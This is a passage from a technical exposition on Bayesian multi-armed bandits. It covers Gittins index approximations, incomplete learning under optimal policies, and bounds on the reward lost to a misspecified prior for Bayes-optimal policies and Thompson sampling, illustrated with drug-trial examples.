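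G ≈ m + v/√(2c) − 0.583·v/√(1+v), where c = −ln γ.

For the drug with v = 1 and γ = 0.9, this gives a bonus of 0.160 after rescaling, compared with an exact value of 0.156 and an uncorrected value of 0.218. The formula is inaccurate when v/σ² is large relative to c. With v = 10 and γ = 0.99, it gives 6.5 instead of 3.53, and the best of Yao's combinations gives 3.9. Where the formula is accurate, the bonus is nearly proportional to v, so a doctor who sets the variance to twice its correct value gets a bonus about twice as large as it should be.

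### Two doctors who disagree only about the variance

Suppose an established drug is known to lower blood pressure by 11 mmHg on average. Two doctors both expect a new drug to lower it by 10 mmHg, and both take σ = 10 and γ = 0.99, but one sets v = 10 and the other v = 1. The new drug's index is 13.53 for the first doctor, who tries it because this exceeds 11, and 10.55 for the second, who always uses the established drug.

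If new drugs really vary with variance 10, the narrow prior is wrong. The doctor who holds it collects 11 mmHg per patient, a discounted total of 1,100. He could instead have given the new drug to ten patients and then kept whichever drug had the higher posterior mean. Under the correct prior, treating those ten patients with the new drug loses about 10 discounted mmHg, and the chance of switching to a better drug adds about 43. He therefore loses at least 33 by using the narrow prior, about 3 per cent of his total. The optimal policy would do better still, because it can stop the experiment early or extend it.

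The wide prior can be wrong too. Suppose the new drug's true mean is 10 and the observed responses also average 10. The doctor who set v = 10 keeps prescribing it until her bonus falls below 1, which happens after forty patients, when n reaches 50. Each of those patients loses 1 mmHg, for a discounted total of about 33. She eventually stops because prescribing the drug produces the data that shrink her bonus. The doctor with the narrow prior gets no such data, so he never corrects his error.

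Both doctors have the right prior mean for the new drug's effect. An error in that mean would change an untried drug's index by exactly the size of the error. An error in the variance changes only the bonus in the index, so it affects only how much the doctor explores.

### The index of a very patient decision-maker

Much of the non-Bayesian literature uses upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which score each arm by the highest mean reward that is still plausible given its results, then pull the arm with the highest score. The best-known version adds a margin to the arm's average reward. The margin shrinks as that arm is pulled more often and grows slowly with the total number of pulls.

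Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, showed that the Gittins index turns into such a bound as γ approaches 1. For fixed m, v and σ²,

G(m, v, σ², γ) = m + Φ⁻¹(γ)·√v + an error that vanishes as γ → 1,

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At γ = 0.99 the main term is the value that the doctor believes θ will exceed with probability 1 per cent.

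His proof bounds the index using two simpler problems. For the upper bound, he assumes that one pull reveals θ exactly. For the lower bound, the decision-maker pulls the arm a fixed number of times, then either quits or commits to it permanently. That number grows like the square of ln(1/(1−γ)), which is enough to learn θ almost perfectly but tiny compared with the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) pulls. Both bounds and the quantile equal m + √(2v·ln(1/(1−γ))) plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

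This limit doesn't depend on the noise variance, because a sufficiently patient decision-maker can average away any amount of noise. But at ordinary discount factors the exact index is still well below the limiting quantile. At γ = 0.99 the quantile is 2.33 prior standard deviations above the mean, while the exact index is 1.58 above it when noise and prior have the same variance. For the drug with v = 10, whose noise variance is ten times the prior variance, the quantile gives a bonus of 7.36 and the exact index gives 3.53. Russo warns that confidence-bound rules can explore wastefully because they ignore how long it would take to learn anything from noisy rewards.

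### When the noise variance is also unknown

So far the doctor has known how much patients vary. If she doesn't know this, she needs a joint prior for each drug's mean and noise variance. In the usual conjugate prior, the noise precision (the reciprocal of the variance) has a gamma distribution and, given the precision, the mean has a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to the noise variance. The index theorem still applies because each drug has its own posterior, which changes only when she prescribes that drug.

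According to Smith and Villar, the index keeps a similar form, with the sample variance in place of the known one. It needs a different table because the bonus must also account for error in the estimated variance. The bonus now depends on the responses themselves as well as their number. Two similar early responses make a drug look predictable and so reduce the bonus, even if they were similar by chance. With a known noise variance, the doctor could have calculated the whole sequence of bonuses before treating anyone.

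Not knowing the noise variance also slows learning when the arms' true parameters are fixed. The Lai–Robbins lower bound on the number of pulls of an inferior arm is about ln(H)/d. For an arm whose mean is Δ below the best, d is Δ²/(2σ²) when σ is known. When σ is unknown, d is ½·ln(1 + Δ²/σ²), which is smaller. If Δ equals one noise standard deviation, not knowing σ raises the minimum number of pulls by 44 per cent.

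### Two pulls and no discounting

Many real problems end after a fixed number of patients, with no reason to value the last patient less than the first. The natural index for such a problem with h pulls left is the highest ratio of expected reward to expected number of pulls, over stopping rules that use at most h pulls. Edwards notes that computing this index is little harder than before, and in one respect easier, because the horizon is an exact point to work backwards from. But it requires a separate table for each number of pulls left.

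Pulling the arm with the highest such index is not optimal in general. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two pulls and noise variance 1. The priors are N(0, 1) for arm 1 and N(ν, ½) for arm 2.

One pull of arm 1 moves its posterior mean by a random amount with standard deviation √½ = 0.707. To find its index g, consider pulling it once and pulling it again only if its posterior mean M then exceeds g. At the break-even charge the expected loss on the first pull equals the expected gain on the second, so

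g = E[max(M − g, 0)], with M drawn from N(0, ½).

The solution is g = 0.195. One pull of arm 2 moves its mean by a random amount with standard deviation √(1/6) = 0.408, and the same calculation gives it an index of ν + 0.113. The index rule therefore starts with arm 2 when ν exceeds 0.195 − 0.113 = 0.082.

With only two pulls, we can find the best first choice directly by comparing expected totals. The second pull should go to whichever arm has the higher mean after the first. Starting with arm 1 therefore gives an expected total of E[max(ν, M)], and starting with arm 2 gives ν + E[max(0, M′)], where M′ is arm 2's new mean, drawn from N(ν, 1/6). The totals are equal at ν = 0.116. For any ν between 0.082 and 0.116, the index rule starts with arm 2, although starting with arm 1 is better.

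| ν | Expected total, arm 1 first | Expected total, arm 2 first | Choice of the index rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.308 | 0.239 | Arm 1 |
| 0.100 | 0.335 | 0.318 | Arm 2 |
| 0.150 | 0.363 | 0.399 | Arm 2 |

The proof of the index theorem fails here because an arm's index changes while nobody is pulling it. With two pulls left, arm 1 has an index of 0.195. If the doctor pulls arm 2 first, only one pull is left, so information has no further use and arm 1's index drops to 0. Under geometric discounting, the index of an unpulled arm would not change. The index rule's loss is still small. It is largest when ν is just above 0.082, at about 0.035 noise standard deviations over the two pulls.

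If two normal arms have the same noise variance and one has both the higher prior mean and the higher prior variance, Yao's result implies that pulling that arm first is optimal under geometric discounting. Yao could only conjecture the same for a fixed horizon without discounting.

### How good the fixed-horizon index is

For two arms and a horizon of 2,000, Lattimore computed the true Bayes-optimal policy and compared its regret with the index rule's, holding one mean at 0 and varying the other. The two policies' regret was almost indistinguishable. Smith and Villar left a fixed-horizon index out of their study because the ordinary Gittins index, with a suitably chosen γ, performed almost identically in most trials and took less computation.

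For larger problems, the evidence comes from regret bounds. Lattimore first showed that, with noise variance 1 and h pulls left, the bonus equals √(2v·ln β), where β is at most h/(ln h)^1.5 and, for large h, at least a constant fraction of that. The number of pulls left therefore plays roughly the same role as 1/(1−γ) in Russo's formula. The bonus shrinks to zero as the end approaches, whereas the UCB margin on an arm that isn't being pulled keeps growing until the last pull.

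Lattimore then considered a policy that pulls each of K arms once and afterwards follows the index for a flat prior. At every fixed truth, its regret over H pulls is at most a constant times

Σ (ln(H)/Δᵢ + Δᵢ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is the shortfall of arm i's mean. Apart from the constant, no policy that keeps regret low at every truth can improve on the logarithmic growth. Its worst-case regret is of order √(KH·ln H) when the shortfalls are bounded, which exceeds the lowest possible order by a factor of √(ln H). For two arms, Lattimore proved that the same guarantees hold for the Bayes-optimal policy itself. A policy designed for average reward under a prior can therefore also have a guarantee at each single truth, although here the prior is a flat one that favours no arm.

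In simulations with 2, 5 and 10 arms and horizons of 1,000 and 10,000, the flat-prior index had clearly lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling. In most cases it also modestly beat OCUCB, a refined confidence-bound rule that uses the horizon.

With any other normal prior whose variances are all positive, regret still grows no faster than a constant times ln(H)·Σ 1/Δᵢ, and the constant does not depend on the prior. But this holds only in the limit of long horizons, and a badly chosen prior may cause much more regret before then. Lattimore doubts that anyone will find a reassuring bound for shorter horizons. A prior that makes regret unusually low when one particular arm is best must make it much higher when another arm is best. A poor prior can also last longer than in ordinary prediction, where incoming data soon correct it, because a bandit policy chooses which data it collects.

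### Optimistic indices for an unknown horizon

The doctor must know H to compute the fixed-horizon index, but needs only γ for the ordinary index. However, Gutin and Farias point out in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that for any fixed γ below 1, there is a two-armed problem in which the ordinary index policy's regret grows in proportion to H, because the policy may stop pulling the better arm too early. They therefore use a discount factor that rises with each pull, equal to 1 − 1/t at pull t.

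Recomputing exact indices for a changing γ would be slow, so they use an approximation, from which Russo later derived his upper bound. They assume that the first pull will reveal the arm's true mean R, and take as the index the λ that solves

λ = m + γ·E[max(λ − R, 0)],

where m is the current mean of R. Since this assumes more information than a pull really gives, the result is never below the true index. For a success-or-failure arm with a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, the equation becomes λ = 0.5 + 0.45λ², which gives 0.760 against the exact 0.703. For a normal arm with γ = 0.99 and equal prior and noise variances, it gives a bonus of 1.72 standard deviations, much closer to the exact 1.58 than the quantile's 2.33. The approximation is poorer when rewards are noisy. For the drug with v = 10 its bonus is 5.44, compared with 3.53. Assuming that the truth comes out after K pulls instead of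 one brings the index closer to the exact value, at the price of more computation.

Gutin and Farias proved that for success-or-failure arms with uniform priors, the one-pull version matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound on long-run regret, including its constant. This holds for every fixed set of success rates with a single best arm, even if the rates were not drawn from a uniform distribution. In their simulations, the one-pull version also outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading Bayesian rules.

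## One known arm and one unknown arm: optimal policies that stop learning

A doctor who uses the exact index and a correct prior can still abandon the better arm early, which is the problem Gutin and Farias set out to avoid. This can happen even in the simplest case, where she knows the success rate of only one of two arms.

Suppose an established treatment works for half of patients. A doctor has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on the success rate of a new treatment, and the discount factor is 0.75. The new treatment actually works for 80 per cent of patients, but the doctor doesn't know this at the start.

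### Dropping the better treatment

The untried treatment has an index of 0.621, so the doctor gives it to the first patient. If that patient doesn't recover, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 2) and the index drops to 0.426. This is below 0.5, so she switches to the established treatment. Its results carry no information about the new one, so the new treatment's index stays at 0.426 and she never returns to it. This happens with probability 0.2, even though the new treatment is better.

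Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that she would never return under a class of weights on future rewards that includes a fixed horizon, just as with discounting.

Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, calculated these indices by a different method from calibration. They let the decision-maker reset an arm to its starting state at any time, as if she had never seen its results. If V is the highest expected total she can then collect, and τ is the number of pulls before a reset, then

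V = (expected discounted reward before the reset) + E[γ^τ]·V.

The index is (1−γ)·V, the discounted reward per unit of discounted time. At γ = 0.75, V is 2.484 for Beta(1, 1), 1.702 for Beta(1, 2) and 1.272 for Beta(1, 3). Multiplying these values by 1−γ = 0.25 reproduces the indices tabulated earlier from Gittins's 1979 paper.

She should quit after one failure because the established treatment then gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 expected discounted successes, more than she can expect if she tries the new treatment again. Under Beta(1, 2), one more trial of the new treatment gives 1/3 of a success on average. Even if that trial revealed the true success rate exactly, the better of the two treatments would then have an expected rate of only 0.542. With a remaining discount weight of 3, the expected total would be 0.333 + 3 × 0.542 = 1.958. A real trial reveals much less, so its expected total is even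 lower.

She may also quit later, and does so as soon as failures outnumber successes. When the two are equal, the new treatment's mean is exactly 0.5 and its index is higher, so she continues. When failures are one ahead, the index is 0.464 for Beta(2, 3), 0.477 for Beta(3, 4) and 0.484 for Beta(4, 5), and it stays below 0.5 at all higher counts.

The sequence success, failure, failure has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, which raises the chance of quitting to at least 0.232. To include every such sequence, let x be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. Either treatment fails for the first patient, or it succeeds and failures then have to gain two on successes. This gives x = 0.2 + 0.8x², whose relevant solution is x = 0.25.

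### Why the policy is still optimal

For a true success rate θ above one half, the same reasoning gives a quitting probability of (1−θ)/θ. Averaged over the uniform prior, this means the doctor eventually abandons 39 per cent of the new treatments that are better than the established one. Many of these are only slightly better, but even a treatment that works for 70 per cent of patients has a 43 per cent chance of being abandoned.

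Her policy averages about 2.27 discounted successes, and no other policy averages more. Using either treatment throughout averages 2, and someone who knew the true rate in advance would average 2.5. Trying the new treatment for longer would gain successes if it is good and lose them if it is bad, and after a first failure the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

If the new treatment works for 80 per cent of patients, her expected discounted total is 3.0 out of a possible 3.2. The loss is small partly because discounting gives little weight to the patients who come after she has quit. A hospital following the same policy but counting 1,000 patients equally would have a one-in-four chance of losing about 300 successes, or 75 on average, and its expected loss would keep growing in proportion to the number of patients. Policies designed for low regret whatever the true success rates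 are avoid this by continuing to test each arm occasionally.

### A prior too pessimistic to be tested

If the doctor's prior is Beta(1, 3) instead, she expects the new treatment to work for a quarter of patients. Its index is 0.318, which is too low for her ever to try it. If the treatment really works for 80 per cent of patients, she loses 1.2 of the 3.2 available discounted successes, six times as much as the doctor with the uniform prior.

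Like the doctor with the narrow prior for the blood-pressure drug, she never finds out that her prior was wrong. All her data come from the established treatment, so her posterior for the new one remains Beta(1, 3) however many patients she treats. If the success rates of new treatments are in fact uniformly distributed, she loses about 0.27 discounted successes on average by using her prior. The next section examines this kind of loss more generally.

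*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) uses the same prior in a traffic example. Commuters choose between a road with a known expected delay of 1/2 and a road on which the probability of a delay of 1 equals the share of commuters using it. Each newcomer has a Beta(1, 3) prior on the probability of a delay-free trip on the second road. If the discount factor is below 1/3, every optimal policy always uses the known road. The second road therefore stays empty, and commuters never learn that it would have no delays.

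Greater patience eventually changes the decision, but only when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Even if one trip revealed the second road's true delay rate, trying it would not be worthwhile at any γ below 0.94. Fudenberg and He prove that every optimal policy starts with the second road once γ³ exceeds 70/71, or γ exceeds about 0.995.

### Incomplete learning with several unknown arms

Economists call it incomplete learning when a decision-maker has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior arm. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that this can happen under an optimal policy with two success-or-failure arms. In his model, a seller doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. The seller learns about a price only by charging it, and may optimally stop experimenting before finding the more profitable one.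 Two shops with the same beliefs and the same kind of customers can therefore end up charging different prices permanently because their first few customers, by chance, behaved differently.

An optimal policy can also settle on the worse arm when both arms are unknown. Suppose two new treatments both have uniform priors, with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and γ is 0.75. The doctor starts with the better one, and with probability 0.2 it fails on the first patient. Its index then falls to 0.426 and stays there while she uses the other treatment. With probability 0.6, the other treatment succeeds on its first patient, and its index then stays above 0.426 at least until its failures exceed its successes by two. The probability that this never happens is 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70. The chance that she uses the worse treatment for ever is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.70, or about 8 per cent.

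Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, extended the result to general reward distributions. They assume geometric discounting and independent arms, each belonging to one of a finite number of types. Whenever an optimal policy selects an arm, that arm has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. The decision-maker may therefore stay with one arm forever and never learn that another is better.

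They also found that good arms are more likely to survive than bad ones if higher rewards are always relatively stronger evidence for types with higher means. Success-or-failure arms satisfy this condition. Without it, an arm of a better type can be less likely to survive.

*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gives a simple proof that covers both Rothschild's result and the finite-type one. Incomplete learning is therefore a general feature of optimal play under discounting.

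### The limit of complete patience

Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, studied independent success-or-failure arms with a common prior that satisfies a mild regularity condition. He proved that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy tends to the "rule of least failures", which pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties by choosing the one with the most successes.

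Failures matter most because a very patient decision-maker wants an arm that almost never fails. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the prior density at θ by θ, which is close to 1 for such arms, while a failure multiplies it by 1−θ, which is close to 0. Even a long run of successes therefore does little to make up for one failure.

The rule of least failures learns completely. Any arm with a success rate below 1 eventually fails again, and the rule then switches to another arm, so it pulls every arm infinitely often. Jacko therefore lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning, since the claim is true only with discounting.

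Complete learning does not guarantee a high reward. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the better arm fails once every five pulls on average and the worse arm once every two. Because the rule keeps the two arms' failure counts level, the worse arm receives an average of two in every seven pulls indefinitely. The rule collects enough data to identify the better arm with certainty, but does not use that information to stop pulling the worse one.

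For any fixed γ below 1, the optimal policy follows the rule of least failures only at first. Jacko, summarising Kelly, describes three stages in which the policy gathers information by following the rule, gradually departs from it, and finally stays with one arm. At γ = 0.9, for example, an arm that started from a uniform prior and has nine successes and one failure has an index of 0.869, so the doctor prefers it to an untried arm with an index of 0.703. The rule of least failures would choose the untried arm. As γ rises, the first stage gets longer, but it lasts for ever only in the limit. The limiting rule can therefore learn completely although the discounted policies that approach it do not.

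### How patience reduces the loss at each truth

Kelly's result describes the limiting policy, but not how much reward a patient decision-maker loses at a given true success rate. Patience helps considerably in the example with the established treatment. At γ = 0.9 the index of Beta(1, 2) is 0.5001, just enough to justify another trial after one failure. The doctor now quits only when failures are two ahead, so for any true success rate above one half, the probability of quitting is the square of what it was.

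The table gives this probability for several true success rates of the new treatment. It also gives the normalised regret, which is the discounted regret multiplied by 1−γ, or equivalently the weighted average loss per patient.

| True success rate | Chance of quitting, γ = 0.75 | Chance of quitting, γ = 0.9 | Normalised regret, γ = 0.75 | Normalised regret, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
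| 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Fudenberg and He proved that, for a broad class of priors, normalised regret goes to zero uniformly over truths as γ approaches 1. For any tolerance, there is a level of patience beyond which regret is below that tolerance at every possible truth. This is stronger than convergence at each truth separately, where some truths could require far more patience than others. Uniformity matters in their traffic example because the delay rate depends on how many commuters try the road, and so changes as commuters become more patient.

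Their condition on the prior uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to rewards with more than two possible values. Take a product of independent Dirichlet densities, one for each arm, and multiply it by a function f(θ), where θ now stands for the unknown parameters of all the arms. The condition is that

0 < c₋ ≤ f(θ) ≤ c₊ < ∞

for some constants c₋ and c₊. Independent beta priors satisfy it with f = 1. Correlated priors can satisfy it too. For two success-or-failure arms with rates p₁ and p₂, one example is the density 1 + ρ(2p₁−1)(2p₂−1), where ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

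The result also holds for finite mixtures of such products. Unlike the index theorem, it therefore covers the earlier case in which all new treatments belong to the same unknown group, good or poor.

Lattimore's earlier guarantee for the Bayes-optimal policy with two normal arms relies on a proof that the policy never pulls an arm whose upper confidence bound is below the larger of the two indices.

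### From average regret to regret at the truth

The proof first bounds the optimal policy's average regret under the decision-maker's current posterior. Let N = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, and consider a simple policy that pulls each arm about N^(2/3) times and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. The trial phase adds regret of at most a constant times N^(2/3). Afterwards, the average loss per pull is at most of order N^(−1/3), the size of the sampling error, so the loss over N pulls is also at most of order N^(2/3). The optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the same posterior, so its average regret can't be larger than the simple policy's.

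This average could still be low when regret at the truth is large, if the posterior gave the truth almost no weight. The condition on the prior prevents this by ensuring that, with high probability, the posterior always gives at least some fixed weight κ to a small neighbourhood of the truth, however the decision-maker chooses her arms. An arm that is clearly inferior at the truth is also inferior throughout this neighbourhood, so if she expected to pull it often there, her average regret would be too high for an optimal policy.

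The last step relates the pulls she expects to the pulls she actually makes. Fudenberg and He divide time into blocks of at most N pulls. A block ends early if the number of times an arm has given some outcome, plus one, doubles. For arms with plenty of data, the posterior predicts the next results almost correctly. For the others, because the blocks are short, the true probability of the observed results can exceed the predicted one by at most a factor of order N^(1/6). The expected number of bad pulls in a block is then at most of order N^(2/3) × N^(1/6) = N^(5/6), apart from histories of small probability. This is a vanishing fraction of N as N grows.

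The bound also holds when someone else evaluates the policy with a higher discount factor than the decision-maker's, even one arbitrarily close to 1. This includes the hospital that weights all patients almost equally. The probability of settling on an arm that is worse by any fixed amount must therefore also go to zero as the decision-maker becomes more patient. The guarantee can fail for an evaluator whose horizon is a vanishing fraction of hers, because such an evaluator may see only the reward she gives up by experimenting.

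But the theorem concerns a limit, and its proof gives no sharp rate. The prior Beta(1, 3) meets the theorem's condition, yet a doctor with this prior never tries the new treatment at γ = 0.9.

### A prior under which patience does not help

An optimal policy can fail to learn which arm is better even when the prior gives positive probability to every region of possible truths. Fudenberg and He show this with two arms, A and B, that can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The prior puts 90 per cent of its weight on the possibility that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10 per cent uniformly over all pairs of reward distributions. Suppose A in fact always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. Every optimal policy then pulls A for ever, whatever the discount factor, and earns 1/2 less per pull than it would from B.

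The reason is that pulling A can provide evidence about B. A reward of 0 or 1 from A would rule out the possibility that B is worthless, so the decision-maker prefers to wait for one before trying B. Compared with pulling B immediately, waiting saves 1/2 if B is worthless, for an expected saving of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If B is not worthless, the expected wait is two pulls, each of which loses at most 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. These are discounted totals, and neither depends on γ, so a more patient decision-maker would make the same choice.

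When this is the true state, the signal never comes. Each reward of 1/2 from A raises her probability that B is worthless, from 90 per cent at the start to 99.8 per cent after ten pulls, and so strengthens the case for waiting.

The prior gives this exact truth probability zero, but the problem extends to nearby truths. If A gives a reward other than 1/2 with a small probability r, the decision-maker waits 1/r pulls on average before she tries B. However patient she is, every neighbourhood of the original truth has positive prior probability and contains truths with r below 1−γ. Under these truths, she spends most of her effective horizon waiting, and her normalised regret is roughly 1/4 or more.

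The example depends on the concentrated weight that links the two arms. If the arms were independent, A's rewards would carry no information about B, so there would be no reason to wait for them. Fudenberg and He also construct a three-player game in which the priors have continuous densities, positive everywhere inside the parameter space, and two players still never experiment. There, too, free observations make the two players more pessimistic about an option they haven't tried, but the game supplies feedback that an ordinary bandit does not.

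They leave open whether a correlated prior that has a positive density everywhere but doesn't meet their condition can cause the same failure in an ordinary bandit. They also leave open the case of independent priors whose densities vanish faster than any Dirichlet density at the edge of the parameter space. An example for a success-or-failure arm is a density proportional to exp(−1/(1−θ)), where θ is the success rate. This density is so small near θ = 1 that it can't be written as a beta density times a function bounded away from zero.

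## A policy computed from the wrong prior: how much reward is lost

The guarantees for patient decision-makers hold only in a limit, but a doctor treating ten or a hundred people needs to know how much reward she can lose by using a wrong prior. As before, she follows π_P, the best policy for her own prior P, while success rates follow Q, so she loses V(π_Q, Q) − V(π_P, Q). The horizon here is H pulls without discounting, and every reward lies between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

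### A bound from the distance between the priors

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If a quantity always lies between 0 and H, its averages under P and Q therefore differ by at most H·TV(P, Q).

Take any fixed policy π, and let g(θ) be its expected total reward when the truth is θ. A policy is only a rule for choosing an arm after each history, so g does not depend on how likely θ is. It lies between 0 and H, and its averages under the two priors are V(π, P) and V(π, Q). Changing the prior therefore changes the value of a fixed policy by at most H·TV(P, Q). Applying this twice gives

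V(π_Q, Q) ≤ V(π_Q, P) + H·TV(P, Q)
 ≤ V(π_P, P) + H·TV(P, Q)
 ≤ V(π_P, Q) + 2H·TV(P, Q).

The middle step holds because π_P is the best policy under P. So the doctor loses at most 2H·TV(P, Q).

The argument does not use the posterior, and it works for priors of any shape, including correlated ones. With geometric discounting, 1/(1−γ) replaces H. For several independent arms, the distance between the joint priors is at most the sum of the distances between the priors on each arm.

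For a single pull, the factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one of two treatments always works and the other never does. A doctor thinks each is equally likely to be the good one and happens to pick A, but B is the good one with probability 0.5 + δ. The distance between her prior and the true one is δ. She succeeds with probability 0.5 − δ, whereas picking B would have succeeded with probability 0.5 + δ, so she loses 2δ in expected reward.

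The bound is uninformative once the distance reaches one half, because the loss can never exceed H. The uniform prior and Beta(6, 14), the two priors from the doctor's earlier mistake, are about 0.57 apart.

### Ten patients and one new treatment

The bound can be very loose even when it is informative. Suppose the doctor has ten patients, an established treatment with a known success rate, and a new treatment whose prior is either Beta(1, 1) or Beta(2, 2). The two densities are 1 and 6θ(1−θ), and the distance between them is 0.192. The bound allows a loss of 2 × 10 × 0.192 = 3.85 successes.

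Working backwards from the last patient gives the exact loss. If the established treatment works for half of patients, the doctor with the uniform prior drops the new treatment as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. The doctor with the Beta(2, 2) prior does the same, except that if it fails on the first patient, she tries it on a second. Their policies differ only in this case, so either doctor loses very little reward by having the wrong prior.

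The table gives the expected number of successes lost over ten patients.

| Success rate of the established treatment | Doctor assumes Beta(2, 2), truth is uniform | Doctor assumes uniform, truth is Beta(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 0.63 | 0.247 | 0.002 |
| 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.183 |

The losses are larger in the lower two rows because there only the doctor with the uniform prior tries the new treatment at all. Even the largest loss, 0.247, is less than 4 per cent of the best policy's 6.55 successes.

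The bound is loose partly because it allows two policies to differ by ten successes at every value of θ. When the established treatment has a rate of 0.5, they can differ by at most 10·|θ − 0.5|, the most that choosing between the treatments can gain or lose. Replacing H with this limit lowers the bound from 3.85 to 1.04. The rest of the looseness arises because the two policies agree after almost every history, which a distance between priors cannot reflect.

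### Small changes in the prior and large changes in behaviour

The doctor with the Beta(2, 2) prior is indifferent about trying the new treatment when the established one has a success rate of about 0.63. Near that rate, a tiny change in her prior is enough to switch her from never using the new treatment to starting with it. The switch can matter a great deal, depending on the new treatment's true success rate. Trying the new treatment raises her expected total from 6.3 to about 8.5 if it works for 90 per cent of patients, but lowers the total to about 5.8 if it works for 30 per cent.

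These gains and losses cancel when averaged over her prior, which is why she was indifferent. The value of the best policy cannot jump, because it is the maximum of many policies' values, each of which changes by at most H·TV.

Policies that are not optimal lack this protection. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the extreme example of a rule that always pulls one particular arm if the prior gives that arm any probability of being the best. Raising the probability from zero to one in a billion changes every pull, and the new choices may be much worse than the old ones.

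### Thompson sampling and the square of the horizon

Thompson sampling reacts more smoothly, since a small change in the posterior changes its choice probabilities only slightly. But it is not optimal under its own prior, so the middle step of the derivation is not available. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a different bound. Writing TS_P for Thompson sampling with prior P, they showed that

|V(TS_Q, Q) − V(TS_P, Q)| ≤ 2H²·TV(P, Q).

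The proof compares two doctors who treat the same patients, one using Q and the other P, and coordinate their random draws to make the same choice whenever possible. As long as their histories are the same, the probability that their next choices differ is at most the distance between their posteriors.

After some histories, the two posteriors can be much further apart than the priors P and Q were, but their average distance over data drawn under Q is at most 2·TV(P, Q). The proof compares the joint distributions of truth and data under the two priors. These are exactly TV(P, Q) apart, because the data depend on the prior only through the truth. A hybrid distribution draws the data as under Q, then draws the truth from P's posterior given those data. It differs from P's joint distribution only in how the data are distributed, so it is at most TV(P, Q) from P's joint distribution and at most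 2·TV(P, Q) from Q's. The distance between the hybrid and Q's joint distribution equals the average distance between the posteriors.

Over H pulls, the probability that the doctors ever make different choices is at most 2H·TV(P, Q). If they do, their totals differ by at most H, and multiplying the two gives the bound 2H²·TV(P, Q). For the ten patients above, this is 38.5 successes, nearly four times the number of patients. The bound is useful only when the distance between the priors, TV(P, Q), is below 1/(2H).

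The theorem also covers rules that use n posterior draws per decision, but its bound then has an extra factor of n, so the guarantee weakens as n grows. One such rule is a sampling version of the knowledge gradient, which looks one pull ahead. The exact Bayes-optimal policy need not satisfy the theorem's condition for any n, but the 2H·TV bound still applies to it.

In at least some problems, the loss from Thompson sampling with the wrong prior does grow as H². Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which this loss is about H²ε/2 when there are many more arms than pulls and the distance ε between the priors is far below 1/H. One would expect a loss of this size if, at each pull, the wrong prior had probability ε of causing a mistake that forfeited all the remaining reward, with half the horizon left on average. A Bayes-optimal policy computed from the same wrong prior would lose at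 most 2Hε, so over a long horizon it would earn more than Thompson sampling in these problems.

With few arms, Thompson sampling is much safer than the H² suggests. At each truth, regret over H pulls also lies between 0 and H, so the first step of the derivation applies to it as well, and a policy's average regret under Q exceeds its average regret under P by at most H·TV(P, Q). With K arms and the correct prior, Thompson sampling's average regret is at most √(½·HK·ln K). Under the wrong prior it is therefore at most

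√(½·HK·ln K) + H·TV(P, Q).

With two arms, 1,000 pulls and a distance of 0.01, this comes to about 36, compared with 20,000 for the H² bound. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, prove a result of this kind for any policy, measuring the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed prior from the real one.

### How much probability the prior gives the truth

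These bounds average over Q, whereas Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, fix the true model and ask how Thompson sampling's regret depends on p, the prior probability of that model. They study two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. If no outcome is overwhelmingly more likely under one model than under the other, regret is at most of order √(H/p) when p is small and √((1−p)H) when p is close to 1. They also found problems in which regret is that large.

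For small p, the hard problem has one arm with a success rate of ½ under both models. The other arm has a rate of ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one, so only pulls of the second arm are informative. Thompson sampling at first pulls it with probability p. If the posterior did not change, there would be about pH informative pulls, whereas detecting a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. Setting Δ near 1/√(pH) makes the two numbers comparable. Thompson sampling then rarely pulls the better arm for a good part of the horizon and loses about HΔ = √(H/p) in reward.

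With H = 10,000 and p = 0.01, for instance, Liu and Li set Δ to 0.035. At the initial rate, the policy would pull the better arm about 100 times, which is too few to reliably tell a success rate of 53.5 per cent from one of 46.5 per cent, and it could lose up to 354 successes.

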